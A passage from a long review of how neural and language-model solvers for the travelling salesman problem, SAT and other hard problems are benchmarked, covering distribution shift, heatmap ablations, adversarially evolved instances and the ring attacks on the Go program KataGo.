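| 40 cities in three clusters | 1.86% | 40 cities, spread evenly | 26.38% |
| 40 cities, coordinates up to 1 | 1.48% | 40 cities, coordinates up to 5 | 282.55% |

The most revealing test, in the last row, multiplies every coordinate by 5, which makes all tours five times as long but doesn't change which route is best. The network's tours became almost as bad as random ones, which are about 300% too long for 40 random cities. A program can easily fix this by shrinking any map to fit the unit square before passing it to the network. But the test shows that the network had learned to respond to particular coordinate values as well as to the shape of the map.

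Manchanda and colleagues doubted that one network could work for every distribution. They proposed training a network on several distributions so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, organised their study around five questions that a user might ask: how solvers perform on small maps like those in training, on larger maps like those in training, on new layouts, on new sizes, and on established benchmark maps that differ in both layout and size. Unlike most earlier researchers, they used strong classical competitors and tuned one of them, LKH, on the networks' training maps. LKH is Keld Helsgaun's program, which found the tour of the Korean bars.

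On 100 uniformly placed cities, a network called POMO, which builds tours step by step, had a gap of 0.13% after training on similar maps. The gap rose to 0.92% when the cities in the training maps were clustered and to 0.67% when the training maps had only 50 cities. For DACT, a network that improves existing tours, training on 50-city maps raised the gap much more, from 0.66% to 27.5%. The loss in performance therefore depends on the solver's design and on how the training and test maps differ, which makes "learned solvers don't generalise" too crude a summary.

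The fifth question produced a more surprising result. The 30 benchmark maps had between 1,000 and 10,000 cities and came from geography, industry and chip design. Each solver had ten attempts at each map, and adding up the published results gives the number of times it found the best known tour:

| Solver | Best known tour found, out of 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| EAX, a classical program that recombines good tours | 233 |
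| NeuroLKH, a network advising LKH, trained on mixed maps | 153 |
| LKH with default settings | 117 |
| LKH tuned on mixed maps | 75 |

Tuning had made LKH's gap at least 40 times smaller on three of the four sets of generated maps, but on the benchmark maps, the version tuned on a mixture of uniform and clustered maps did worse than the untuned version. Any solver optimised on a generator's output risks fitting that generator too closely, whether or not it uses a neural network. Learning can still help on unfamiliar maps, where NeuroLKH did better than the classical program it guides.

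### FrontierCO

In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of 16 learned solvers on eight NP-hard problems. The solvers included three systems in which a language model writes the algorithm. They took test instances from competitions and public collections and divided them into an easy set, which the best classical programs can now handle, and a hard set, which is still difficult for those programs. Every solver had one processor core and up to an hour per instance, and the neural solvers also had a graphics processor.

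The table gives average gaps on the hard sets for the best neural solver and the best language-model system on each problem. Choosing the best after the fact makes both kinds of system look better than they would in practice, because nobody would have known in advance which system to pick.

| Problem | Classical solver | Best neural solver | Best program by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set of unconnected points in a network | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
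| Smallest set of points adjacent to all the others | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| TSP | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Choosing facilities of limited capacity | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| Choosing a fixed number of such facilities | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Steiner trees | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

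A gap of 100% in this table means that the solver ran out of memory or time on every run before finding a valid solution. Unlike the usual gap formula, FrontierCO's divides by the objective value of the solution found, so its gaps never exceed 100%.

The solver LEHD's performance fell the most. Its designers had reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard set of random maps. Feng and colleagues measured 10% on their easy TSP maps and 77% on their hard ones. The usual formula would put the 10% at about 11%, so the difference in formula explains none of the increase. The 77% is harder to interpret because it averages long tours with outright failures. On the largest map, LEHD would have needed to run its network 10 million times to produce one tour, and it ran out of time.

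We also can't tell from these figures whether size or structure made LEHD perform worse. The easy maps are established benchmark maps with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, so they differ from the usual training maps in both respects. The hard maps are artificial and have between 10,000 and 10 million cities. LEHD's worst result therefore comes from very large generated maps and is poor evidence about real ones. The comparison does refute the idea that 0.72% measured LEHD's skill at the TSP in general. Finding the cause would require testing LEHD on real maps with 1,000 cities and uniform maps with 100,000, in the kind of factorial design that Hooker recommended for SAT.

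Two smaller experiments in FrontierCO come closer to isolating the effect of structure. In one, Feng and colleagues trained networks to predict the extra junctions in Steiner trees. One network learned this quickly when the points lay on a flat map, but another made no progress on instances without such a map. The other experiment used asymmetric routing problems, in which a trip can be longer in one direction than the other, taken from crane scheduling, robotics and similar work. On the hard set, where no instance had more than 932 cities, a network designed for real asymmetric maps had a gap of 15.5%, compared with 0.08% for LKH-3, the current version of Helsgaun's program.

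### Algorithms written by language models

Unlike the neural solvers, the three language-model systems in FrontierCO have a model write a program from a description of the problem. The system runs the program on a small set of practice instances, returns the result to the model, and prompts it for another version, 64 times in all. The system then runs the best version on the test instances without further help from the model, so the solver being tested is an ordinary algorithm.

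Some of these programs had smaller gaps than the best classical solver. On the easy set for the first problem in the table, the system Self-Refine had a gap of 1.30%, against 1.51% for the specialist program KaMIS. On the hard delivery problems, the system FunSearch had a gap of 6.52%, against 6.74% for the specialist program HGS. This second margin is tiny for a set of only ten instances whose individual gaps varied by several percentage points. FunSearch's program can reasonably be said to have matched HGS on these instances, which is still impressive for a program that no expert wrote.

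The systems were far less reliable than these results suggest. On the same ten delivery problems, the other two systems had gaps of 10.0% and 27.5%, even though they used the same language model. On the hard TSP maps, all three had gaps between 32% and 38%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the model can combine known methods in new ways but can't judge which combinations will work. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since the systems selected their TSP programs on practice maps with 1,000 cities and the hard test maps had at least ten times as many.

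The programs mostly combined well-known techniques, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution so that it can later reach a better one. This matters little to a delivery company, but it affects what we can conclude about the model. Writing a good program from known parts is evidence that the model programs well and knows the literature widely. Feng and colleagues saw no sign that it had invented a better method for an NP-hard problem. They used o4-mini, a small model from 2025. Newer models write much better programs, so current systems would probably score higher.

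### The network or the search?

Many of the strongest learned results combine a network with a classical search. The network produces a "heatmap", a table that rates every pair of cities by how likely the best tour is to link them directly. A search program, called Monte Carlo tree search, then uses these ratings to build a starting tour and tries to improve it by swapping legs as 2-opt does, sometimes more than two at a time. It favours new legs with high ratings and raises the ratings of legs that helped. This search can repair many bad predictions, so a short final tour doesn't show that the heatmap was good.

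Xia and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with a formula, which they called SoftDist. It rates the leg from city *i* to city *j* as

exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)/τ) / Σ exp(−*d*(*i*, *k*)/τ),

where *d* is distance, the sum runs over every city *k* other than *i*, and τ is the only adjustable number. A small τ concentrates the ratings on the very nearest cities. Trying various values on practice maps gave 0.0051 as the best setting for 1,000 cities. At this setting, a neighbour 0.01 away gets about seven times the rating of one 0.02 away. At all three sizes they tested, the best τ was about a third of the typical distance to a city's closest neighbour.

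With the search at its default settings, SoftDist had gaps of 1.44%, 2.20% and 3.13% on maps of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cities. It beat three of the four neural heatmaps at every size where they could be compared. The fourth, DIFUSCO, had smaller gaps of 0.51%, 1.18% and 2.77%, but its training required near-optimal tours for every map size. DIFUSCO also took 28.5 minutes to produce its heatmaps for the 10,000-city test set, longer than the 17 minutes the search took to use them, while SoftDist took less than a tenth of a second to produce its own.

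Later in the same paper, Xia and colleagues tested an even simpler baseline, a blank heatmap that gave every leg the same rating. They ran the search with improved settings from the designers of UTSP, a neural solver. At 500 cities, the blank heatmap had a gap of 1.06%, compared with 1.03% for SoftDist and 1.09% for UTSP. At 1,000 cities, the gaps were 1.85%, 1.73% and 1.65%, respectively. Because a blank heatmap contains no predictions, nearly all of the quality of these tours must have come from the search.

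In *Comment on paper* (2024), Yimeng Min, who had led the work on UTSP, rejected the claim that a simple baseline can outperform complex methods. He pointed out that SoftDist's gap at 1,000 cities was larger than UTSP's in almost the same time. He added that Xia and colleagues had counted the time spent reading and writing files for UTSP but not for SoftDist, had generated SoftDist's heatmaps on newer hardware, and had tuned SoftDist but not its rivals.

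Min is right about 1,000 cities, and right that tuning only one's own method is unfair. But his objection concerns a difference of 0.08 percentage points, which is reversed at 500 cities. The criticism of neural heatmaps also doesn't depend on SoftDist winning. If a one-parameter formula nearly ties with a trained network, the network has learned little that the search could use beyond a preference for short legs. He also doesn't discuss the blank heatmap, which came within 0.2 points of UTSP's result.

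### Tuning the search for every heatmap

*Beyond the Heatmap* answers the complaint about tuning by choosing the best search settings separately for each heatmap. With the neural heatmap from a solver called DIMES, the gap at 10,000 cities ranged from 4.9% to 91.3% depending only on the search settings. An experiment that uses the same settings for all heatmaps may therefore measure which heatmap happens to suit those settings.

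The study also introduced a new baseline, GT-Prior. It looks at shortest or near-shortest tours and counts how often they go to a city's nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on. Each leg on a new map then gets the frequency for its rank as its rating. With tuned searches, the gaps were:

| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.79% |
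| UTSP | 0.90% | 1.53% | not available |
| Att-GCN, another neural heatmap | 0.69% | 1.09% | 3.02% |
| DIFUSCO | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.36% |
| SoftDist | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.94% |
| GT-Prior | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.13% |

UTSP's heatmaps now did worse than blank ones at both sizes. DIFUSCO's did best at 500 and 1,000 cities, where they halved the gap left by a blank heatmap, so DIFUSCO's network clearly contributes something. GT-Prior did best at 10,000. The blank heatmap is a slightly generous baseline, because it removes the network's predictions but the search still uses distances to decide which legs to consider, and short legs tend to be good.

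GT-Prior also transferred best to other sizes. On 10,000-city maps, using heatmaps designed for 500 cities raised DIFUSCO's gap from 2.36% to 5.27% and SoftDist's from 2.94% to 3.90%, while GT-Prior's stayed at 2.13%. SoftDist needs a different τ for each size because distances change when a map becomes more crowded, although ranks do not. Results were mixed on uneven layouts when the heatmaps and settings were based on uniform maps. GT-Prior had the smaller gap on clustered maps of 10,000 cities (0.35% against 1.96% for DIFUSCO), but DIFUSCO was ahead on all three kinds of uneven map with 1,000 cities.

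Feng and colleagues had removed DIFUSCO's network in a different way, and their result seems to contradict the one above. On their easy TSP maps, DIFUSCO combined with 2-opt had a gap of 4.19%, while 2-opt alone had 20.09%, so the network accounted for about 16 points. With the tuned tree search on uniform 1,000-city maps, it accounted for 0.63 points. The maps were different, but the main reason is probably that 2-opt is a weak search and leaves much more for the network to improve. A network's contribution depends on the search it is paired with, so a component-removal test should use the strongest search available as well as the one the designers chose.

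Some of FrontierCO's results also look like an accidental test of solvers with their networks removed. On the hard facility location problems, three learned solvers had the same average gap, 55.35%, with the same spread. All three use a network to guide the same kind of classical program. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to produce identical results if they had influenced the answers, so the classical program had probably found its solutions before the networks' guidance made any difference. Two networks for Steiner trees, trained in different ways, also tied at 13.10% on the hard set. Someone who tested only one solver from each group would have attributed its result to the network.

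### Equal time on comparable machines

Neural solvers are often advertised as fast alternatives to classical ones. Wu and colleagues list unfair comparisons as one reason why specialists in classical methods have been slow to accept them. Classical programs can also stop early, and a comparison should let them. Feng and colleagues ran LKH-3 and three neural solvers in fast modes on maps of increasing size. These are the results for the smallest and largest maps:

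| Solver | 1,002 cities | 18,512 cities |
|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.70% in 0.2 seconds | 1.22% in 5 seconds |
| SIL | 0.82% in 27 seconds | 5.56% in 41 seconds |
| DIFUSCO | 4.25% in 3 seconds | 30.67% in 266 seconds |
| LEHD | 17.02% in 6 seconds | 29.64% in 4,767 seconds |

The solvers ran for different lengths of time here, but LKH-3 was both faster and better on each of these maps, so giving every solver the same time could only have widened its lead. When one solver is faster and another is more accurate, a fair comparison requires equal time. Xia and colleagues therefore ran LKH-3 and the guided search on the same processor for the same time. LKH-3's gap was about a third of the gap for DIFUSCO's heatmaps, the best of the group, at 10,000 cities and about a fortieth at 500 cities.

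Learned solvers can still be faster than LKH and use less electricity when there are many small maps to solve. Liu and colleagues tested solvers on 10,000 maps of 50 cities and stopped LKH as soon as its tours were as good as POMO's. LKH took 259 seconds on 32 processor threads, while the basic version of POMO took 2.6 seconds on a graphics processor and used about 3% as much electricity. At 100 cities, POMO was still about 20 times faster, but its electricity use rose to about a quarter of LKH's. A more accurate version of POMO, which solves eight rotated or reflected copies of each map and keeps the best tour, used more electricity than LKH.

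These figures exclude training, which used a million maps for each combination of size and layout. That training could be worthwhile for a delivery company that plans thousands of short rounds in the same city every day, and the company's past rounds would make good training data. Liu and colleagues imagine the same company expanding into a second city with different roads and customers. Its records from the first city would then be a poor guide to how well the network would do in the second, and the company would be safer using a classical solver until it had enough rounds from the second city to test the network.

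## Searching for the instances that break a system

A delivery company that tests a network on real rounds from its second city is sampling, and a sample seldom contains rare failures. Another design is to search for the instances on which the system does worst, using each result to decide what to try next. A basic search works like this:

1. Start with an instance that has a known correct answer.
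2. Make a small change to it.
3. Find the correct answer to the changed instance without relying on the system under test.
4. Run the system on the changed instance. If it does worse than before, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the time runs out.

The bee that always flew to the nearest flower is a simple example. On the line, its nest was at 0 and its flowers at 1, −1.5 and 4, and its tour was 18.2% longer than the shortest one. Step 3 is easy here, because the length of the shortest tour on a line is twice the distance between the outermost points. Moving the flower at −1.5 to −1.1 raises the gap to 19.6%, so the search keeps the change. Moving the flower at 4 to 3.2 then raises it to 23.3%. Moving that flower again, to 3, makes the bee fly there second and gives it the shortest tour, so the search undoes the move. Smaller moves bring the gap ever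 closer to 25%.

Mistakes in step 3 distort the results more here than in an ordinary test, because the search keeps changes that make the system disagree with the answer key. If the key is sometimes wrong, the search will tend to collect those cases and count them as failures.

### Evolved maps

Researchers often run the search on a population of instances. *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution* describes a program that starts with 30 random maps of 100 cities. It scores each map by the effort a chosen TSP solver needs to find a near-optimal tour, and favours the harder maps as parents. To make a new map, the program takes each city at random from one of two parents, then moves a few cities to random places. It repeats the whole process for 600 generations.

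*A Novel Feature-Based Approach to Characterize Algorithm Performance* (2012), a study of the leg-swapping heuristic 2-opt, gives a reason to search for instances. Random maps and medium-sized maps from TSPLIB, a standard public collection, varied too little in difficulty to show what makes a map hard for 2-opt. An evolutionary program could produce both very easy and very hard maps for comparison. It scored maps by the quality of 2-opt's tours, not by the number of swaps, so the hard maps were ones where 2-opt produced poor tours, not just ones where it was slow.

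*Generating Instances with Performance Differences for More Than Just Two Algorithms* (2021) points out that a search aimed only at poor performance may return many near-copies of one instance. A hundred evolved maps may then all expose the same weakness, so later search programs also reward variety.

An instance that is hard for one solver may be easy for another. Vercesi (2022), in *Hardness of Metric TSP instances*, reports pairs of instances where the first took longer than the second with Concorde but less time with a different solver. She also used a generator that adjusts the distances to widen the gap between the shortest real tour and the shortest fractional one, which is the lower bound Concorde starts from. Three of the resulting instances had only 35 cities and took between two and fifteen minutes each, while a TSPLIB instance with 1,032 cities took three seconds. Comparing solvers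 on instances evolved against one of them is therefore unfair to that solver.

### Mapping what a benchmark covers

Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed instance space analysis to show which kinds of instance a benchmark contains and which it lacks. The method describes each instance by features, which are numbers that a program can compute without solving the instance. *Feature-Based Diversity Optimization for Problem Instance Classification* (2015) mentions a set of 47 features for the TSP, covering, for example, distances, clusters, angles and the convex hull. One of Vercesi's features is the standard deviation of all the entries in the distance table after each is divided by the largest. For the square with sides of length 1, this gives 0.37, counting the zero distance from each city to itself.

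The next step is to keep the features that best predict how well the solvers do and combine them into two coordinates, each a weighted sum of the features. Every instance then becomes a point on a flat map. *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions* (2022) did this for the problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It reduced nine features to two coordinates, using software that chose the weights so that the features and the solver's running time changed as steadily as possible across the map.

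Researchers can then outline each solver's footprint, the region where it performs well. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) measures a footprint's area, how densely instances fill it, and its purity, the share of those instances the solver actually handles well. If two solvers' footprints conflict, the purer footprint keeps the disputed area.

Plotting a benchmark on the same map shows its gaps. If all its instances lie in one corner, a high score supports a claim about that corner only. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) describes an extension by Smith-Miles and Simon Bowly that evolves new instances to fill the gaps. The program follows the same loop but keeps changes that move an instance towards an empty part of the map, whether or not they make the instance harder.

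Some gaps in the map can't be filled, because no instance has that combination of features. For example, a set of cities that all lie on the convex hull can't also have a cluster in the middle. The map leaves out anything its features don't measure. Gent and Walsh's formula, which took a week of computation, resembled the easy formulas around it on every feature they checked, so it would have appeared among them.

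*Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) treats a larger footprint, the area of the instance map where a solver performs well, as a sign of broader effectiveness. This is reasonable for comparing solvers on one map, but the area doesn't measure the share of a user's actual instances that a solver handles well, and it would change if the map were built from other features.

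Features that predict difficulty in one collection may also fail to predict it in new instances. Vercesi trained a program to label instances as easy or hard from three features, and it did very well on held-out instances from the same collection. On 30 further instances, it correctly labelled all 15 hard ones and all eight from TSPLIB, but mislabelled four of the seven easy random ones as hard. The hard instances in her collection came from a few special families, so the program may have partly learned to recognise those families.

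### Edits that keep the answer known

Testing neural solvers this way takes thousands of altered instances, and solving each one from scratch would be slow. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoided re-solving them by allowing only edits whose effect on the answer they could prove.

A known solution to a formula still works after literals are added or deleted, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. For example, setting B to true satisfies "A or B" and "not A or B", and it still does if A is deleted from the first clause. If a formula has no solution, deleting literals from its clauses or adding new clauses can't create one.

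For the TSP, they add a city. If inserting the new city between two neighbours on the best tour adds less distance than inserting it between any other two cities, the best new tour is the old one with that insertion. This is because removing the new city from any other tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best tour, and inserting the new city there added at least as much distance. On the square with sides of length 1, a city 0.1 outside the middle of one side adds 0.02 there and at least 0.30 anywhere else.

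Geisler and colleagues tested NeuroSAT, a 2019 network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. A generator added clauses to each formula until it became unsatisfiable, then kept the versions with and without the last clause, so counting clauses was almost no help in predicting satisfiability. Their attack changed up to 5% of the literals and sometimes added clauses to unsatisfiable formulas. It used the network's internal values to calculate which edits would increase the error most, rather than trying edits one by one.

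| Test formulas | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on altered formulas too |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Altered at random | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Altered by the attack | 50.0% | 54.0% |

Half of the formulas were satisfiable, so an accuracy of 50.0% is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell mostly on the satisfiable formulas, to below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the literals was enough to make NeuroSAT misclassify more than half of the satisfiable formulas.

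The attack refutes any claim that NeuroSAT can judge satisfiability for formulas of this size in general. But the random edits lowered accuracy by less than three points, which suggests that failures are uncommon. The altered formulas were easy for conventional solvers, which handle formulas with 40 variables almost instantly. One of these solvers had labelled NeuroSAT's training data.

Training on altered formulas recovered only four points, while ordinary training on 10% more data recovered none. Training on altered formulas also raised accuracy on formulas with 100 to 300 variables from 64.4% to 67.0%, so the network learned something useful beyond how to resist the attack.

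The attacks on two TSP networks had mixed results. One network predicted whether a map had a tour no longer than a given length. When such a tour existed, adding five cities made its prediction wrong in most cases. The other network produced tours, and on 20-city maps the same kind of attack raised its optimality gap to just above 2%, about what furthest insertion, the trivial baseline, achieves on unaltered maps. This second attack chose cities to make the network's predicted legs differ from the best tour's, because maximising tour length directly proved too difficult. A more direct attack might do more harm.

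The networks in these tests are old, but newer ones also have individual weaknesses. Gao, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared several leading neural routing solvers instance by instance in *Neural Solver Selection for Combinatorial Optimization*. None was best on every instance, and changing the distribution almost reversed their ranking. The researchers also trained a network to choose a solver for each map, which reduced the gap on TSPLIB by 0.88 percentage points compared with the best single solver. Choosing between solvers helped because they did not all fail on the same maps.

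### An opponent trained to beat a Go program

Neural routing solvers were never the best at their task, which may explain their weaknesses. Go programs can test this explanation because they have been far stronger than any human for years. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. With 4,096 visits per move, the 2022 version was much stronger than the best human players.

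Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to get the move it would play, but had no access to the network's weights. When KataGo played without search, their first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which lost under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use.

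That win could look like a technicality, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

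The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being better at Go overall. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

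Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the weakness.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using 32 visits. By the rule of three, the adversary's true win rate was probably below 6%, but that bound applied only to this adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo using 4,096 visits.

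Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness by leading the network to evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails on rings.

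| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used rings. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the first adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, so more search helps KataGo but doesn't solve the problem. The team also found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

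The nine rounds gave some protection. With at least a little search, the final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The rounds also show how easily a weak search for failures can make a system look strong. The adversary did poorly in three rounds, but the last adversary beat those three versions of KataGo too, so the earlier searches had probably got stuck. Anyone who had stopped at one of those rounds could have concluded that KataGo was secure. When a search finds no failures, its report should therefore include how much computation the search used and whether it had succeeded against other systems.

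The transformer loses too, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training instead. Rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them.

### KataGo in 2026

A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary games than these win rates, none of which measures how often it goes wrong there. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game badly and then won the next two. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead. So the best human still needed a head start in normal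 play, even though an expert using the ring trick had beaten KataGo after giving it one.

Which of the two results matters depends on who chooses the instances. Average performance is a sensible guide for a delivery company, because its customers don't pick their addresses to confuse its planning software. It is less reliable for a Go program, because an opponent can steer every game towards a ring.

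Top Go programs may still have this weakness. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported that the Chinese champion Ke Jie had said in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing like a fool, even when giving them a nine-stone handicap. His description resembles the ring attack, but his remark wasn't a test of any particular version.

KataGo's training site reports that the main program began switching to transformer networks later that month, and that these are stronger than its earlier ones. The site gives no results against ring attacks. Its ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, where rings seldom arise, so a higher rating is little evidence that the new networks can handle them.

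## Language models as problem difficulty is varied

An adversarial search can prove that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how a system's performance changes across ordinary instances. To study this in language models, which are programs trained to continue text, researchers have usually run a difficulty sweep. They write a generator with a setting that is supposed to make instances harder, produce a batch at each level, and plot accuracy against the setting.

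If accuracy falls as the difficulty setting rises, the cause may be the size of the instance, the amount of searching it requires, or a surface feature such as a long list of clauses. Most settings change several of these together. Raising the clause density of a random 3-SAT formula with ten variables from 2 to 11 lengthens it from 20 clauses to 110. It also cuts the average share of assignments that satisfy the formula from about 7% to almost zero, and usually changes the right answer from satisfiable to unsatisfiable.

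### Random formulas near the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) ran such a sweep on about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables. In one version, the model saw the formula as lists of numbers. In the other, each clause was a diner with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes so that every diner got a liked dish or avoided a disliked one. If no choice worked, the model was supposed to return an empty answer.

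GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the phase transition. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers, did better near the transition than the other four did on easy formulas. On satisfiable formulas, the other models' accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, while R1's stayed about level. Hazra and colleagues concluded that most models rely on statistical features that disappear near the transition, and that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

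These formulas are all too small to be hard for solvers, which fail on large random formulas because the work grows exponentially with size. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments. At a density of 4.3, a program that tried them all would check at most about 44,000 clauses, which takes a computer about a millisecond.

Even at this size, the number of solutions falls near the transition. At a density of 4.3, an average of about three of the 1,024 assignments work, compared with about 71 at a density of 2. A model that guesses an assignment and then repairs it a few times will do worse when solutions are scarce, even if a systematic search would take little computation. At high densities, a model can also score well by giving up. Hazra and colleagues describe models that called a long formula impractical to solve by hand and returned the empty answer, which is also the correct answer when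 no solution exists.

The four weaker models' accuracy also dipped near the transition for 2-SAT, a polynomial-time problem, so NP-hardness can't be the cause of that dip.

Guessing would not keep R1's accuracy level as difficulty varies, but a systematic search would. R1's written working often resembles backtracking, though it sometimes overlooks a clause or stops before trying every branch. This is good evidence that R1 can carry out a search procedure on a ten-variable formula, but weak evidence that it can do so on a formula with 50 variables. R1 could also use up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its working, compared with limits of 8,000 to 16,000 for the other models, which may explain some of its lead.

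Newer models have replaced all five, so the 10% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the curve is still hard to interpret. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) begins with a similar sweep, asks whether accuracy on it measures reasoning at all, and then turns to paired formulas.

### Separating density from proof difficulty

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, made formulas harder for solvers while keeping the density almost the same. The formulas describe a parity puzzle on a network. Each link is a variable that counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and each junction requires its links to have either an odd or an even sum. Adding up the sums at all the junctions counts every link twice, so the total must be even, and no assignment can work if an odd number of junctions require an odd sum. For example, if all three corners of a triangle require an odd sum, each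 side must differ in value from the other two, which is impossible with only two values.

Resolution, the form of reasoning behind clause-learning solvers, can only combine clauses and has no step for adding numbers. Writing a parity requirement on *k* links takes 2^(*k*−1) clauses. On a network shaped like a ladder, a resolution proof can work along it from one end. At each rung it only needs to track the parity of the two rails ahead, so the clauses stay short and the proof stays small.

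An expander is a network with few links at each junction but no bottleneck, so dividing the junctions into two large groups always cuts many links. A proof that works through an expander must at some point handle a parity requirement on all the links between the junctions it has covered and the rest. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution proofs for parity formulas on expanders are exponentially long.

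Every junction in Verma's expanders has three links, which gives four clauses per junction and a density of 2.67. A ladder with 12 junctions has a density of 2.5. Clauses in both kinds of formula have at most three literals.

To check that the design worked, Verma counted conflicts, the contradictions a clause-learning solver reaches before it finishes. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had on average 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, and the expanders were also harder for five other solvers. But Verma tested the language models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because the models' accuracy approaches a floor on larger ones. At those sizes the ratio was only about 3.5, so the contrast in difficulty was much weaker in the models' tests than at 60 variables.

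Three models each judged 60 formulas of each kind in the table. If the formulas that are hard for solvers were also hard for language models, the models should have done better on ladders.

| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
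| Random, density 3 | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

The gap in favour of ladders was 20 points for Llama 3.3, −32 for Llama 4 and 17 for Mistral, or 1.7 points when pooled. The gaps for the two Llama models are in opposite directions, and both are too large to put down easily to chance, so the small pooled gap does not mean that the type of network had no effect.

Density doesn't explain the results either. A model that relied on counting clauses and variables would get every random formula right and every expander and ladder wrong. None of the three models came close to that pattern, and Llama 4 got none of the dense random formulas right.

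Verma asked the models only for a verdict, and every expander and ladder formula is unsatisfiable, so the scores in the first two rows show how often a model answered "unsatisfiable", whether or not its reasoning supported that answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Llama 3.3 answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas from a different set of generators. That study therefore also reports how often a model that answers "satisfiable" can give an assignment that works. Mistral's scores are also hard to interpret because it gave no verdict on 29% of all the formulas, and Verma counted those as wrong.

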